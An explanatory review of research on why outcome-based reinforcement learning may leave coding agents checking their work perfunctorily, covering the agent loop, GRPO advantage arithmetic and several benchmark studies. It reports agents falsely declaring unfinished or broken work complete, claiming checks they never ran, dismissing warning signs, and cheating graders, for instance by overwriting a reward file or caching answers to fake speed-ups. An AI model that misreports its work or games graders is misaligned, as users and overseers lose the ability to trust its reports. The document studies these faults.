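# Why outcome-based reinforcement learning produces perfunctory verification in coding agents

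## What is perfunctory verification, and what might cause it?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop, running commands, reading the output and editing files. Developers give such agents whole jobs, such as fixing a bug in a large codebase or moving a web application to a newer framework. An agent usually checks its work before stopping, most often by writing and running a few tests. This verification is perfunctory when it could not have exposed the likely defects, or when it exposed one and the agent ignored it. The agent then tells the user that the job is done, and the user finds the defect later.

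Developers train many of these agents with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which gives each attempt a single reward based on its end result, not the steps taken. This training is an obvious possible cause of perfunctory verification because the reward never depends directly on whether the agent checked its work. But other parts of an agent's training could produce the same behaviour, and in at least one published case an agent checked its work more carefully after outcome-based training than before.

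### The agent's loop and one step of training

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The software around the model, called the harness, sends it the user's request, instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a tool call, such as a shell command that runs a test suite, or a message to the user. After a tool call, the harness executes the command, appends the output to the text so far and queries the model again. A message to the user ends the run, so the model's output determines when work stops, and nothing in the loop independently checks that the work is finished. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a similar cycle of gathering context, acting and verifying results. The model's output determines what each step involves, so how thoroughly the results are verified depends on the model.

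Training repeats this loop many times. A rollout is one complete attempt at a training task, from the instruction to the point where the agent stops. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) drew 16 tasks at each training step and had the model attempt each one eight times. When a rollout ended, a grader (whatever computes the training reward, here a set of test programs) examined the state the agent had left behind. On tasks that changed an existing codebase, the grader ran tests of the requested behaviour, which were hidden from the agent while it worked, and tests of existing behaviour that had to stay intact. The reward on these tasks was the fraction of requested-behaviour tests that passed, or zero if any existing behaviour broke. A rollout that passed 3 of 12 requested-behaviour tests scored 0.25, and one that passed all 12 but broke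 existing behaviour scored zero.

A reward of 0.25 may be poor on an easy task and excellent on a hard one, so the training algorithm compares each rollout with the others on the same task. The result is the rollout's advantage:

A_i = (R_i − mean R) / std R

Here R_i is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the whole group. Suppose the grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and two of eight rollouts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The update then makes the text of the passing rollouts more probable and the text of the failing ones less probable.

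Every token the agent generated in a rollout gets the same value, because the formula, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), assigns the normalised reward to all tokens of an output. Mehta and colleagues excluded tool outputs from the calculation because the model did not write them. A passing rollout might contain a careful test, a pointless command, a mistaken remark about a warning and a cheerful closing message, and all four would get +1.73. *TRACE* (2026) notes that an outcome reward can rank a successful rollout above a failed one but cannot separate useful tool calls from redundant or harmful ones within a rollout. The shared value makes the credit noisy but does not by itself bias it in the wrong direction, since over many groups checking still becomes more common if the rollouts that contain it pass more often.

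*VeriGate* (2026) points out that when all rollouts of a task get the same score, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that task. Mehta and colleagues calculated that with pass-or-fail rewards and eight rollouts, this happens 43% of the time on a task that the agent passes one time in ten. This is one reason they gave partial credit.

### Four forms of perfunctory verification

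- No check: the agent rewrites a function that parses dates and stops without running any code.
- A check too narrow to fail: the specification asks for default values in both named and anonymous functions, and the agent tests only anonymous ones, the sole kind its code handles.
- A check built on the same mistaken assumption as the code: the agent treats a two-dimensional physics problem as one-dimensional, then compares its solver with reference data that it produced in one dimension.
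- A warning seen and dismissed: the agent gets NaN ("not a number") where the documentation requires 0, and accepts it because the older code did the same.

Only the date parser example is invented. Mehta and colleagues found the function and physics examples in runs of their model before they trained it. The NaN example comes from *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark of long chains of programming requests. The agent in that example stopped with more than three hours left.

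Other researchers have made roughly the same distinctions. *DeployBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can get the software behind research papers running, uses the term "self-validation drift" for cases where an agent runs a real check, but the check has the wrong target, is weaker than the grader's, or omits a requirement of the task. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a feature in stages, records the strongest check an agent ran and its reason for stopping, including whether it dismissed or ignored a failure. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, used six categories of faulty checking and a separate label for runs with no visible check. They allowed several labels per run, which is sensible because a test can be narrow and also rest on a false assumption. Sorting runs this way takes judgement. Three language models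 that applied the same written definitions to 249 failed runs chose identical sets of labels for only 104, although requiring every label to match is a demanding standard.

A reasonable test that misses an obscure defect is not perfunctory, and neither is a failed repair. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei et al., 2026) treats starting a check, detecting an error and repairing it as separate abilities, and an agent that finds its mistake but tries and fails to fix it lacks skill. The paper also reports that agents began some check after 99.5% of their complete solutions, so the main thing to explain is why the checks they run are weak.

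### Checking, reporting and cheating

A false completion claim is a fault of reporting. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines overclaiming as reporting work in the final response that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do, such as claiming to have read a file it never opened. This definition does not depend on whether the finished code is correct. An agent that skips a check and writes "I did not run the integration tests" has reported its work accurately, while an agent that tests thoroughly can still make a false claim by announcing success after seeing a test fail.

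In practice, the two faults often occur together and are hard to tell apart. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, includes one in which a developer asked an agent to verify a task again, item by item. The agent replied that all 10 items were in place and that the feature worked from end to end. In the next message, the developer reported an error caused by a missing database column for the data the feature was meant to store. The paper classes this as inaccurate self-reporting and lists the cause as impossible to determine. The agent may have run a weak check and reported it honestly, or it may have claimed checks it never ran.

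Perfunctory verification differs from cheating the grader, which means getting the reward without doing the task. An agent that checks its work perfunctorily may be honestly attempting the task, while one that cheats may test its trick carefully. Zeng and colleagues attacked their own graders while building them to find weaknesses. In one attack, a background process overwrote the file that held the reward. In another, a cache returned stored answers to repeated inputs, which made an encryption function appear to run 194 times faster, compared with 38 times faster for the reference solution. Blocking such tricks doesn't necessarily make an agent check its work better.

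### Five explanations

The first possible cause is a grader that runs only final tests. A rollout then earns the same reward whether the agent checked its work or happened to get it right. If the tests also miss some requirements, the agent gets no reward for checking those requirements and no penalty for the defects that remain.

Limits on steps and tokens are another possible cause. Every check uses some of both, and training may cut a rollout off at a fixed limit or apply a length penalty, which lowers the reward for longer rollouts. If rollouts that stop sooner score better, agents learn to skip the checks that seem least likely to matter.

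When no test suite can score the work, developers may take the reward from a model judge, a language model that scores another model's work. A lenient judge could have a similar effect. If a confident summary and a list of passing tests raise the score, training favours work that looks verified over work that has been verified.

Perfunctory verification may instead begin before reinforcement learning, when the model learns to imitate code and tests that people wrote. People often test little beyond the case they had in mind. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces at least sometimes, and thorough checking may be too rare for it to strengthen.

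Finally, people who rate an agent's answers may prefer a report of success to a list of doubts, and training on their ratings then makes the agent report success more often. Thorough checking tends to lower the agent's reward in this case, because it turns up reasons not to report success.

Each of these explanations has some support even before any direct test. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) cites studies in which test-based graders passed wrong solutions, failed correct ones and departed from what users intended. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt reported that agents oversell their work and stop early mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard for a program to check. One would expect model judges to supply the reward on such tasks, but hard tasks would also produce more failures under any kind of training. *DeepSeekMath* offers indirect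 support for the idea that reinforcement learning mainly selects among existing habits. Its training made the most common of several sampled answers correct more often, but did not raise the chance that at least one of them was correct. The model was a small one trained on a narrow set of math questions, so it is a weak guide to present coding agents.

More than one explanation could be true at once. An agent might learn to write narrow tests from human code, and a reward based on final tests might fail to correct the habit. The explanations are still worth separating because they imply different remedies and predictions.

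| Explanation | Where checking should be worst | What should change it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final tests only | Requirements that the training tests leave out; tasks the agent usually passes without checking | Broader hidden tests, or a reward for the checks themselves | Checking stays just as poor when the tests cover everything and checks clearly raise the pass rate |
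| Limits on steps and tokens | Long tasks, and the last part of a run | Larger training budgets, no length penalty | Agents trained without tight limits or penalties check just as little |
| Lenient model judges | Work that no program can score, such as designs and written analyses | Judges that run the code or compare the report with the transcript | Agents trained only on test suites show the same faults to the same degree |
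| Habits from human code | Models before reinforcement learning; kinds of software that people seldom test | Demonstrations of thorough checking | Checking gets markedly worse during reinforcement learning, or fails in ways that human testing does not |
| Pressure to please | Requests whose wording shows that the user hopes for success | Rewards for candid reports of unfinished work | Agents with no training on human approval check just as badly |

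The row on limits needs some care to interpret. An agent that learned to hurry under a tight training budget may still hurry when a user gives it four hours. Unused time in such a run is evidence that the agent wasn't short of time during that run, but it is much weaker evidence about its training budget.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

Leading laboratories do not publish full training recipes, so outsiders generally do not know which graders a laboratory used, how long it let rollouts run, or how much of the reward came from model judges and human ratings. Most studies therefore observe finished models. Zeng and colleagues ran nine, Luo and colleagues ten, and Smyth and colleagues twelve. Each model's behaviour reflects all the stages of its training at once. When such a model writes a narrow test, the explanations based on final tests, limits and human habits fit about equally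 well.

Mehta and colleagues published a training recipe that starts from Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with downloadable weights that already solved 60% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of real problems from software repositories. Comparing the model before and after their training shows what the training added, but not where the narrow tests in the starting model came from.

The harness also affects how often an agent checks its work. *PhysCodeGym* (2026), a benchmark for code that reconstructs physical scenes, found that the recorded Codex sessions included an instruction to "proactively run tests, lint and do whatever you need" to complete the task. In one of the two harnesses that Hamdi and colleagues used, the agent could not submit until it had run some code and the latest run had ended without an error. A rule like that nearly eliminates skipped checks but does not improve the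 quality of the tests. The number of checks in those runs would therefore reflect the harness as much as the training.

Changing the incentives in a prompt may also reveal little about the incentives in training. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the faults Greenblatt listed look more like reflexes than pursuit of a reward, since they persist even when the user clearly objects to them. If so, a user might promise to welcome an honest report of failure, see no change, and still not know what the training had rewarded. Experiments that train the same starting model more than once, and vary only the grader, the budget or the judge, avoid most of these problems and deserve more weight than any survey of finished agents.

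## How do coding agents' checks fall short in practice?

Surveys of trained agents can show how their checks fall short, but not what in training caused it. The most detailed is Multi-step SWE (Zeng et al., November 2026), a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks divided into 574 steps. Each step is a full engineering request, such as making a Lua interpreter support the next version of the language, and starts from whatever code the agent left after the previous step. The agent has two to four hours per step, and a timer in its workspace shows how much time remains. A grader then runs its own tests, most of them hidden from the agent, and gives credit only if the work passes them all.

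An agent that checks its work well can still fail hidden tests if they demand something the instructions never mentioned. To reduce this risk, Zeng and colleagues based each task's instruction and tests on the same source, such as a language standard, a project's release notes or the original program's behaviour, and gave the agent either the source or a reference to it. Experienced engineers reviewed every task twice. Some mismatches may remain, but a failing agent usually had access to a definition of the correct behaviour.

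The researchers ran nine models four times on each task. The strongest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of its steps but passed every step in only 18.5% of its runs. On 38 of the 69 tasks, no model passed every step in any run.

### How failed attempts end

Running out of time explains few of these failures. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. For six of the nine models, the median failed step used 24 to 37% of its time budget and left 77 to 93 minutes unused. The main exceptions were Qwen 3.8 Max and MiMo 2.6 Pro, which used up the budget in 39% and 24% of their failed steps. When a model passed a step on some attempts and failed it on others, its passing and failing attempts took about equally long.

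To learn why agents stopped, Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 classify how 2,157 steps ended, without telling it which model had done the work or whether the step had passed. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported completion and named no failing check or missing requirement, so it had either missed the defect or left it out. In another 26%, the agent had checked well enough to find specific gaps and reported them honestly, but stopped without fixing them, with a median of 66 minutes left. The agent cited the time limit in only 3% of failed steps, and 19% ended without a final report.

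Clean completion reports carried little information overall. The grader failed 57% of steps with such a report, compared with 65% of all steps. But the models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 43% of its steps overall but only 26% of those it reported as complete, so its reports were somewhat informative. xAI's Grok 4.7 failed 86% of its steps overall and 82% of those it reported as complete.

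Two features of the benchmark make it hard to treat the 52% as a rate of careless checking. First, most graders retest earlier behaviour, so one overlooked defect can cause several steps in a row to fail. Agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a pass and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Second, about a fifth of the steps ask for faster code, and the grader requires a larger speed-up than the reference solution achieved. In 88.2% of the failures on those steps, the output was correct but the code was too slow, so the agent may have tested its output properly.

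Agents also often declare unfinished or incorrect work complete outside ordinary programming. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu et al., 2026) tested seven models on 306 tasks in professional engineering software, such as programs for mechanical design and circuit layout. In 94% of failures, the agent either declared the task complete or reached the limit on turns. False completions made up 87% of failures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 74% for Claude Opus 5, but 40% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. One agent gave a mounting hole a role that did not match the source circuit board, then reported that it had met every requirement. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were also the two highest-scoring models. They failed less often overall and ran out of turns less often, so false completions were a larger share of their failures.

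Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, tried to count poor checking as a cause in its own right. Their benchmark consists of 20 very long projects, such as rewriting the Kubernetes server-management system in another language. They had a language model read 526 failed runs from ten of the projects and assign each a main cause:

| Main cause of failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty implementation | 219 | 41.6% |
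| Timeout | 165 | 31.4% |
| Cheating the grader | 81 | 15.4% |
| Stopping early | 40 | 7.6% |
| Poor self-verification | 21 | 4.0% |

The same model also flagged some weakness in checking in 524 of the 526 runs, or 99.6%. The 4.0% covers only runs that failed mainly because of inadequate tests, while the 99.6% includes any run where better testing might have exposed the defect, which is true of almost any submission that goes on to fail a test. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that the broader measure hardly distinguishes one failure from another. The 4.0% probably underestimates perfunctory verification, because many of the 219 faulty implementations must also have got past a weak check. Both figures rest on a single model's judgement.

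### What the checks missed

Many steps in Multi-step SWE come with public tests that the agent can run as it works. Zeng and colleagues found that agents typically stopped once these tests, or tests they had written themselves, passed. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 built an engine that lays out web pages according to the CSS standard. The engine passed every public test but gave the wrong size to floats, the boxes that text wraps around. Float layout was covered by 2 public tests and 22 hidden ones.

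Writing more tests does not help if the agent has misread the specification, because the tests repeat the misreading and pass. What mainly set the passing runs apart was a reference that did not depend on the agent's own understanding:

- On a task to implement TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, a passing Claude Opus 5.5 run built an existing conformance test program from packages already on the machine and fixed the bugs it exposed. A failing run by Google's Gemini 4 Argon tested only against OpenSSL, one widely used implementation.
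- On a task involving DWARF, a format for debugging information, a passing run compiled the same programs in two versions of the format and compared the results. The comparison brings out a bug that remained in the code from a failing run by Claude Fable 5.1.
- While moving an old application to newer software, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra upgraded a library that the instructions had not mentioned, and the application then routed two web requests differently. A passing run made the same upgrade, compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and undid the upgrade.

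The agents in each comparison worked on the same task, so easier work can't explain why some passed. But Zeng and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and did not count how often each kind of check led to a pass. The TLS runs also came from different models, and a stronger model may look for better references and write better code to begin with.

A large number of tests can hide the same weakness. In one SWE-Marathon run, Claude Opus 4.7 extended an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in a browser. The agent submitted the work after its own test loop showed 34,212 passes and no failures. The official tests were stricter and included negative cases, in which the interpreter should reject the input. The agent's loop had silently accepted these.

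Sometimes the weak test was already in the project. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) traced a repair to Django, a framework for building websites. The bug was in an object that passes text to an output stream. Calling "flush" on this object should have made the stream send any text it was holding, but the call had no effect. The project's test writes some text, calls flush, writes more text and then checks whether the stream was flushed at any point.

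Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, made every write flush the stream but left the flush command ineffective. The test's two writes were enough to make it pass, and the agent claimed it had fixed the problem. The patch also broke streams that accept writes but have no flush command. Another small model, Devstral, repaired the command itself and passed the same test, so a pass could not be used to tell the correct repair from the wrong one. An agent could have exposed the error by clearing the record of earlier flushes just before calling the command.

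In another Django run, the agent's edit broke a function that the test program needed to start, so neither of the two requested test suites ran any tests. The agent still claimed to have fixed the issue. Gao's experiments used small open models on a few dozen issues, so they show how such errors arise but not how often leading agents make them.

### Defects that agents saw and dismissed

In other runs, the agent found evidence of a defect but explained it away. On a mail-server task in Multi-step SWE, Qwen 3.8 Max had to implement a command that moves messages between folders. It reversed the command's arguments to match a test it had written itself, although the official standard in its workspace specified the opposite order. While migrating code to a newer version of Python, Claude Fable 5.1 ran a type checker, which looks for mismatched kinds of data. The checker flagged 11 methods, but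 the agent judged them acceptable.

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) compares combinations of models and harnesses. It includes a review of every failed run by Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in the openJiuwen harness on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. Of the 45 failed runs, 35 ended with a final report, and all 35 reports stated that the agent had verified every requirement. In three of these 35 runs, the agent had noticed a discrepancy but blamed something other than its solution, such as a fault in its test program or a quirk of the original software. Each discrepancy corresponded to a test that the solution later failed in grading.

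In the other 32 runs, the agent apparently got no such warning from its checks. For this model and harness, checks that could not expose the defect were therefore a much more common problem than ignored warnings. The count covers only this pairing, with one scored attempt per task.

In one failure, the agent had to design the circuitry of an 8-bit game console whose video output matched a reference image pixel for pixel. The agent did not have the reference image, so it wrote a software model of the console and compared the circuit's output with that. It made real repairs that cut the mismatch by a factor of more than a hundred, but a small difference remained. The agent then compared frame 60 from its software model with frame 40 from the circuit, found no mismatch and reported that the output was pixel-perfect. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. In a different harness, the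 same language model fixed the remaining defect and passed.

Agents respond much better to errors that stop them from continuing than to failures in their own tests. Li and colleagues examined 192 signs of failure, such as error messages and failed tests, in pairs of runs on the same task. The most common response was to diagnose or patch the problem, which worked in 116 of 133 cases. But when the decisive sign came from the agent's own test, the failing runs tended to dismiss or skip it. An agent has to fix a crashing program before it can continue, whereas a failed test may itself be wrong. It is reasonable to suspect the test, but a mistake not to check whether the test or the code is wrong.

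Misreading evidence can sometimes make a model too cautious rather than overconfident. In a separate experiment, Gao gave models archived records of test runs and asked them to report the facts and reach a verdict. In one condition, a Qwen3 model reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 responses but gave the right verdict in only 32 of those 40. In the other eight, it wrongly declined to give a verdict.

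In a second experiment, all 122 verdicts were correct, but 16 of the 128 responses misreported facts and another 11 claimed more than the record supported. Stating what happened, judging whether a check passed and deciding how much the result proves are therefore separate skills, and a model can fail at any one of them. These models assessed records they were given, so the results may not apply to agents assessing their own patches.

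### Do agents fail to see the defect, or fail to look?

A software defect often stays hidden until someone runs the right test, so it is hard to know whether the agent would have recognised the problem. Robot tasks make this easier to study because a camera can show the outcome. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) connected Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra to simulated robot arms. The 30 tasks included building a toy house from a picture and folding a T-shirt. Claude Code claimed success in 82.1% of its failures, and Codex did so in 70.9%.

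The researchers then had a model with no history of the attempts judge false claims from 23 of the tasks. The judge saw only the final camera frames, which the agent had already received, and recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model, so the model could often recognise a failure that it had missed at the end of its own run. The agents made most of the claims without looking at the scene again (69.7% for Claude Code and 92.1% for Codex).

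This is good evidence that agents sometimes fail to use evidence they already have, but the detection rates cover only failed attempts, and a judge inclined to find fault would do well on those. Robot agents also receive the decisive evidence automatically, whereas a coding agent has to produce it by choosing a suitable test. The result therefore applies more directly to cases where coding agents ignore warnings than to cases where their tests are too narrow.

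Prompting an agent to check its work again may not help when the check itself is faulty. The openJiuwen harness asks the model to re-check every requirement before it finishes. This request appeared in 54 of Kimi K3's 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, but among the paired runs they read, Li and colleagues found none in which it decided the outcome. On the console task, the agent spent seven more turns re-checking with the same faulty comparison.

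Bai and colleagues tried automatic checks that told the agent controlling a robot when a grasp or placement had failed. The agent succeeded in 73.3% of 60 attempts both with and without the checks. It claimed completion in 14 of its 16 failures without them (87.5%) and 13 of 16 with them (81.2%), a difference too small to show an effect. Even with such checks, the robot can carry out every movement correctly and still not complete the task.

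Giving agents more ways to inspect their work does not reliably help either. Gao and colleagues gave agents a tool for viewing images of their own engineering designs. On tasks without a reference drawing, the tool raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's score from 33.3 to 36.6 but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 48.1 to 41.5. An agent cannot confirm from an image that a hole is exactly the right depth, though it can see whether the hole is missing.

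Luo and colleagues' figure of 99.5% suggests that coding agents nearly always look at some evidence, but they often seem to choose evidence that could not reveal the defect. Less often, they see evidence of the defect and dismiss it.

### How often false reports occur in real use

Benchmark designers choose difficult tasks, so benchmark failure rates are a poor guide to everyday work. Logs of real sessions are more representative, but studies of them use different measures.

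*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* reports 16,118 misalignment episodes in 20,574 sessions, where an episode is a breakdown that became visible because the developer objected. Of these, 22.58% (about 3,640) involved inaccurate self-reporting, usually a premature claim of success. Such episodes occurred in at most 18% of sessions, and probably fewer, since one session can contain several.

A separate analysis of about 8,600 sessions found that about 2% misrepresented success. This figure is a share of all sessions, so it is not directly comparable to the 22.58%, which measures something different. In a third study, 69.3% of the unfaithful claims that agents made about their work overstated success, but this figure does not measure how common unfaithful claims were.

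These figures count faults in reporting, so they don't measure how often agents check their work perfunctorily. The count based on developers' objections also leaves out defects that developers fixed without objecting or never noticed, and weak checking is especially likely to leave defects that nobody notices at the time.

In the same logs, misalignment episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share of episodes involving inaccurate self-reporting rose. That share may have risen only because other faults declined faster. A shift toward command-line sessions late in the period could also have raised it, since inaccurate self-reports made up 26.66% of episodes in those sessions and 20.36% in sessions inside a code editor. Within each type of session, the upward trend was not statistically significant.

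### What these data cannot show about training

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* suggests, as one possible reason for the shift, that rewards may favour working code and responses that announce completion, while honest reporting is harder to measure. The logs cannot be used to test this because they contain no information about how developers trained the models. The larger of the two collections also does not record which model produced each response. In the smaller one, Claude models produced 94.9% of the labelled responses, which leaves too few from other models for a useful comparison.

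Multi-step SWE allows a slightly better comparison, because five of its nine models ran in the same harness, Claude Code. The two Anthropic models named gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps. The other three, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Max and MiMo 2.6 Pro, did so in at most 37%. The harness alone cannot explain this difference, although Anthropic may have trained its models to work well in its own harness. The models also differ in general ability and in every stage of training, so the comparison cannot show whether rewards made the Anthropic models more candid.

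## Does a reward on final tests give an agent reason to check?

A grader that runs only final tests does not reward checking directly. Checking can still increase reward when it leads to a repair that turns a failing rollout into a passing one. The size of the increase depends on how many rollouts checking causes to pass, how many it causes to fail, and whether the grader's tests cover the defects it finds.

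### When a check raises the reward

Suppose the grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the agent has just finished a draft. Five quantities decide whether it should check the draft before stopping:

- q is the chance that the draft would pass the grader as it stands.
- d is the chance that, if the draft would fail, the check exposes a defect that the grader would also catch.
- f is the chance that the agent then repairs the draft well enough to pass.
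- h is the chance that checking leads the agent to break a draft that would have passed.
- c is the cost of the check in reward, for instance through a length penalty.

An agent that stops at once can expect a reward of q. Checking first adds (1 − q)·d·f, the share of drafts that would have failed and now pass. It also takes away q·h, the share that would have passed and now fail, and the cost c. The difference is

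gain = (1 − q)·d·f − q·h − c

This example uses illustrative values, not measurements: q = 0.7, d = 0.4, f = 0.5, h = 0.02 and c = 0. Out of 100 drafts, 30 would fail. The check exposes a defect in 12 of those, and the agent repairs six. The agent also breaks 1.4 of the 70 good drafts. Checking therefore adds 4.6 passes per 100 drafts, a gain of 0.046 per draft.

If the check is shallower and d falls to 0.1, the agent repairs 1.5 drafts and still breaks 1.4, so the gain shrinks to 0.001. If the defect concerns a requirement that the grader never tests, d is zero however good the check is, and the gain is −0.014. The user might value that repair more than any other, but the reward falls slightly because each edit might break something the grader does test.

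Agents nearly always run some check, so the more realistic choice is between a shallow check and a thorough one. With the numbers above, and the same h and c for both, the thorough check is worth 0.045 more than the shallow one. A reward on final tests therefore favours thorough checking, as long as the tests cover the defects in question and the extra work reduces the reward by less than 0.045.

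Even a small risk of breaking good work can matter, because it applies to every good draft and a capable agent produces many of them. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) applies the same accounting to any extra model call that revises an answer. When c = 0, the call helps only if d·f is more than q/(1 − q) times h. That factor is 3 when 75% of first answers are right and 19 when 95% are.

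Reitich also measured how often a revision broke correct work. In one test, a model revised 357 short Python programs that already passed their tests, and 28 of them (about 8%) stopped passing. When the model also received material written by a second model, 100 (about 28%) stopped passing. Both rates are far above the 2% in the example, but they come from small open models making a single revision. A coding agent can run the program before and after an edit and undo the edit if it makes the program worse.

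Whether checking improves an agent's results depends heavily on the quality of the evidence it checks against. Reitich reanalysed older results in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school maths problems and its score fell from 191 to 183, so it must have spoiled at least eight correct answers. When the procedure used the true answers to leave correct ones alone, the score rose to 195. A good test suite gives a coding agent some of the same protection against spoiling correct work. A bad one can lead the agent to break correct code, as when Qwen 3.8 Max reversed a mail command's arguments to satisfy its own mistaken test.

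Better models may also have more trouble catching the mistakes they still make. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors on maths problems were calculation slips, compared with 22% for a stronger DeepSeek model, which made more errors in setting up the problem. GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors over three rounds of review, while the DeepSeek model corrected 20% in the first round and then stopped improving. If coding agents follow the same pattern, d and f fall as q rises, so the gain shrinks faster than the formula suggests with d and f fixed. The comparison is only suggestive, because these were older models that could not check their answers by running tests.

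With partial credit, an agent can raise its reward by repairing only some of a draft's defects. Suppose a draft fails two of 12 tests for unrelated reasons, and the agent has a 20% chance of finding and repairing each defect. Under a pass-or-fail reward, repairing only one earns nothing, and the chance of repairing both is only 4%. Under the fractional reward that Mehta and colleagues used, one repair raises the reward from 0.83 to 0.92. Their reward also dropped to zero if the agent broke existing behaviour, so a check that caught such a break could be worth nearly the whole reward.

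### Does a single reward reinforce shallow checks along with good code?

In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, raised the common objection that shared credit means "every single token gets upweighted" in a successful attempt, including wrong turns. *SWE-MeM* (2026), which trains coding agents to manage their memory, raises the same concern about problematic actions in successful runs. By the same reasoning, an agent that writes good code, runs a weak test and passes the grader could learn to run weak tests.

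That accurately describes one rollout, but the update depends on the whole group, and the failing rollouts push it in the opposite direction. If six of eight rollouts of a task pass, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout has an advantage of +0.58 and each failing one has an advantage of −1.73. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the advantage of a passing rollout directly as the square root of the ratio of failures to passes, here √(2/6).

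Suppose all eight rollouts used the same shallow check. The six passes contribute 6 × 0.58 and the two failures 2 × −1.73, which cancel, so the group as a whole neither encourages nor discourages the check. (The cancellation is only approximate in practice, because each rollout words its check differently and runs it on different code.)

Suppose four rollouts checked thoroughly and all passed, and four checked shallowly, with two passing and two failing. The shallow checks get a total of 2 × 0.58 − 2 × 1.73, or about −2.3, and the thorough ones get about +2.3. Two of the shallow checks received credit they had not earned, but the net effect is still to discourage shallow checking.

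Bay and Yearick (2026) proved a general version of this for pass-or-fail rewards in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. GRPO is the training algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* that uses this advantage formula. Its update for one task equals the standard deviation of the rewards times the difference between the average over passing rollouts and the average over failing ones. A habit that is equally common in passing and failing rollouts therefore cancels out, and one that is more common in failing rollouts becomes less likely.

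Shared credit can reinforce good checking. Mehta and colleagues argue that when a test of the stated requirements leads to a fix, the rollout scores higher relative to its group, and the advantage credits the test along with the fix without a grader needing to recognise the test as good.

The same mechanism can penalise good checks. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) points out that training may suppress useful actions because they occurred in a failed run. For example, one agent might test carefully but find only one of two defects and fail, while another writes correct code at the first attempt and barely tests it. In the group of eight, a careful test in a failing rollout gets −1.73, three times the size of the credit it would get in a passing one.

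These accidents average out over many groups, but detecting a small gain takes a great many. With a gain of 0.046, rollouts with the check pass 74.6% of the time and those without it pass 70%. It takes about 750 rollouts of each kind for that difference to be twice its standard error. With a gain of 0.001, it takes about 1.7 million of each. Mehta and colleagues' entire training run had 108 steps of 128 rollouts, or 13,824 rollouts. These counts are only a rough guide, because training does not perform a statistical test and comparing attempts at the same task removes some of the noise. Even so, a run of that size could plausibly detect the first gain and has almost no chance of detecting the second.

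One remedy is to withhold credit from particular steps. When a rollout succeeds, SWE-MeM's training excludes its malformed and repetitive tool calls from the update, so the success does not reinforce them. Doing the same for shallow checks would require a rule that recognises them. A program can easily detect a malformed command, but detecting a test that could never have failed is much harder.

### Groups in which every rollout passes

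The correction from failing rollouts disappears when there are none. If all eight rollouts pass, every advantage is zero, and an agent that ran a thorough test gets the same update as one that ran nothing. Bay and Yearick call such groups silent. If each rollout passes with probability q, the chance that a group of G rollouts is silent is

q^G + (1 − q)^G

The first term covers groups in which every rollout passes, and the second covers groups in which every rollout fails. At q = 0.95 and G = 8, the total is about 66%, nearly all of it from the first term. The table combines this with the gain from the first worked example, keeping d = 0.4, f = 0.5, h = 0.02 and c = 0. It uses q as the pass rate of a whole rollout, which is slightly too low if some rollouts include useful checks.

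| Chance of passing, q | Gain from checking | Chance that a group of eight is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.134 | 5.8% |
| 0.50 | 0.090 | 0.8% |
| 0.70 | 0.046 | 5.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.002 | 43% |
| 0.95 | −0.009 | 66% |

For easy tasks, the last two columns largely reflect the same fact, that nearly every draft passes. A check then has few failures to prevent, and the groups contain few failures from which the agent could learn. Treating silence as a separate force against checking would count that fact twice. The top row probably overstates the benefit of checking, because an agent will also struggle to find and repair its mistakes on a task it usually fails.

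Silent groups are common in practice. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to a small language model's pass rates on 215,608 maths problems and found that 44% of groups of eight would be silent. Groups of 64 reduced that to 17%, but no group size would help with the 11.2% of problems that the model always or never solved in the recorded attempts. In a simulation that started from the same pass rates, the silent share rose during training because the simulated model mastered more of the problems.

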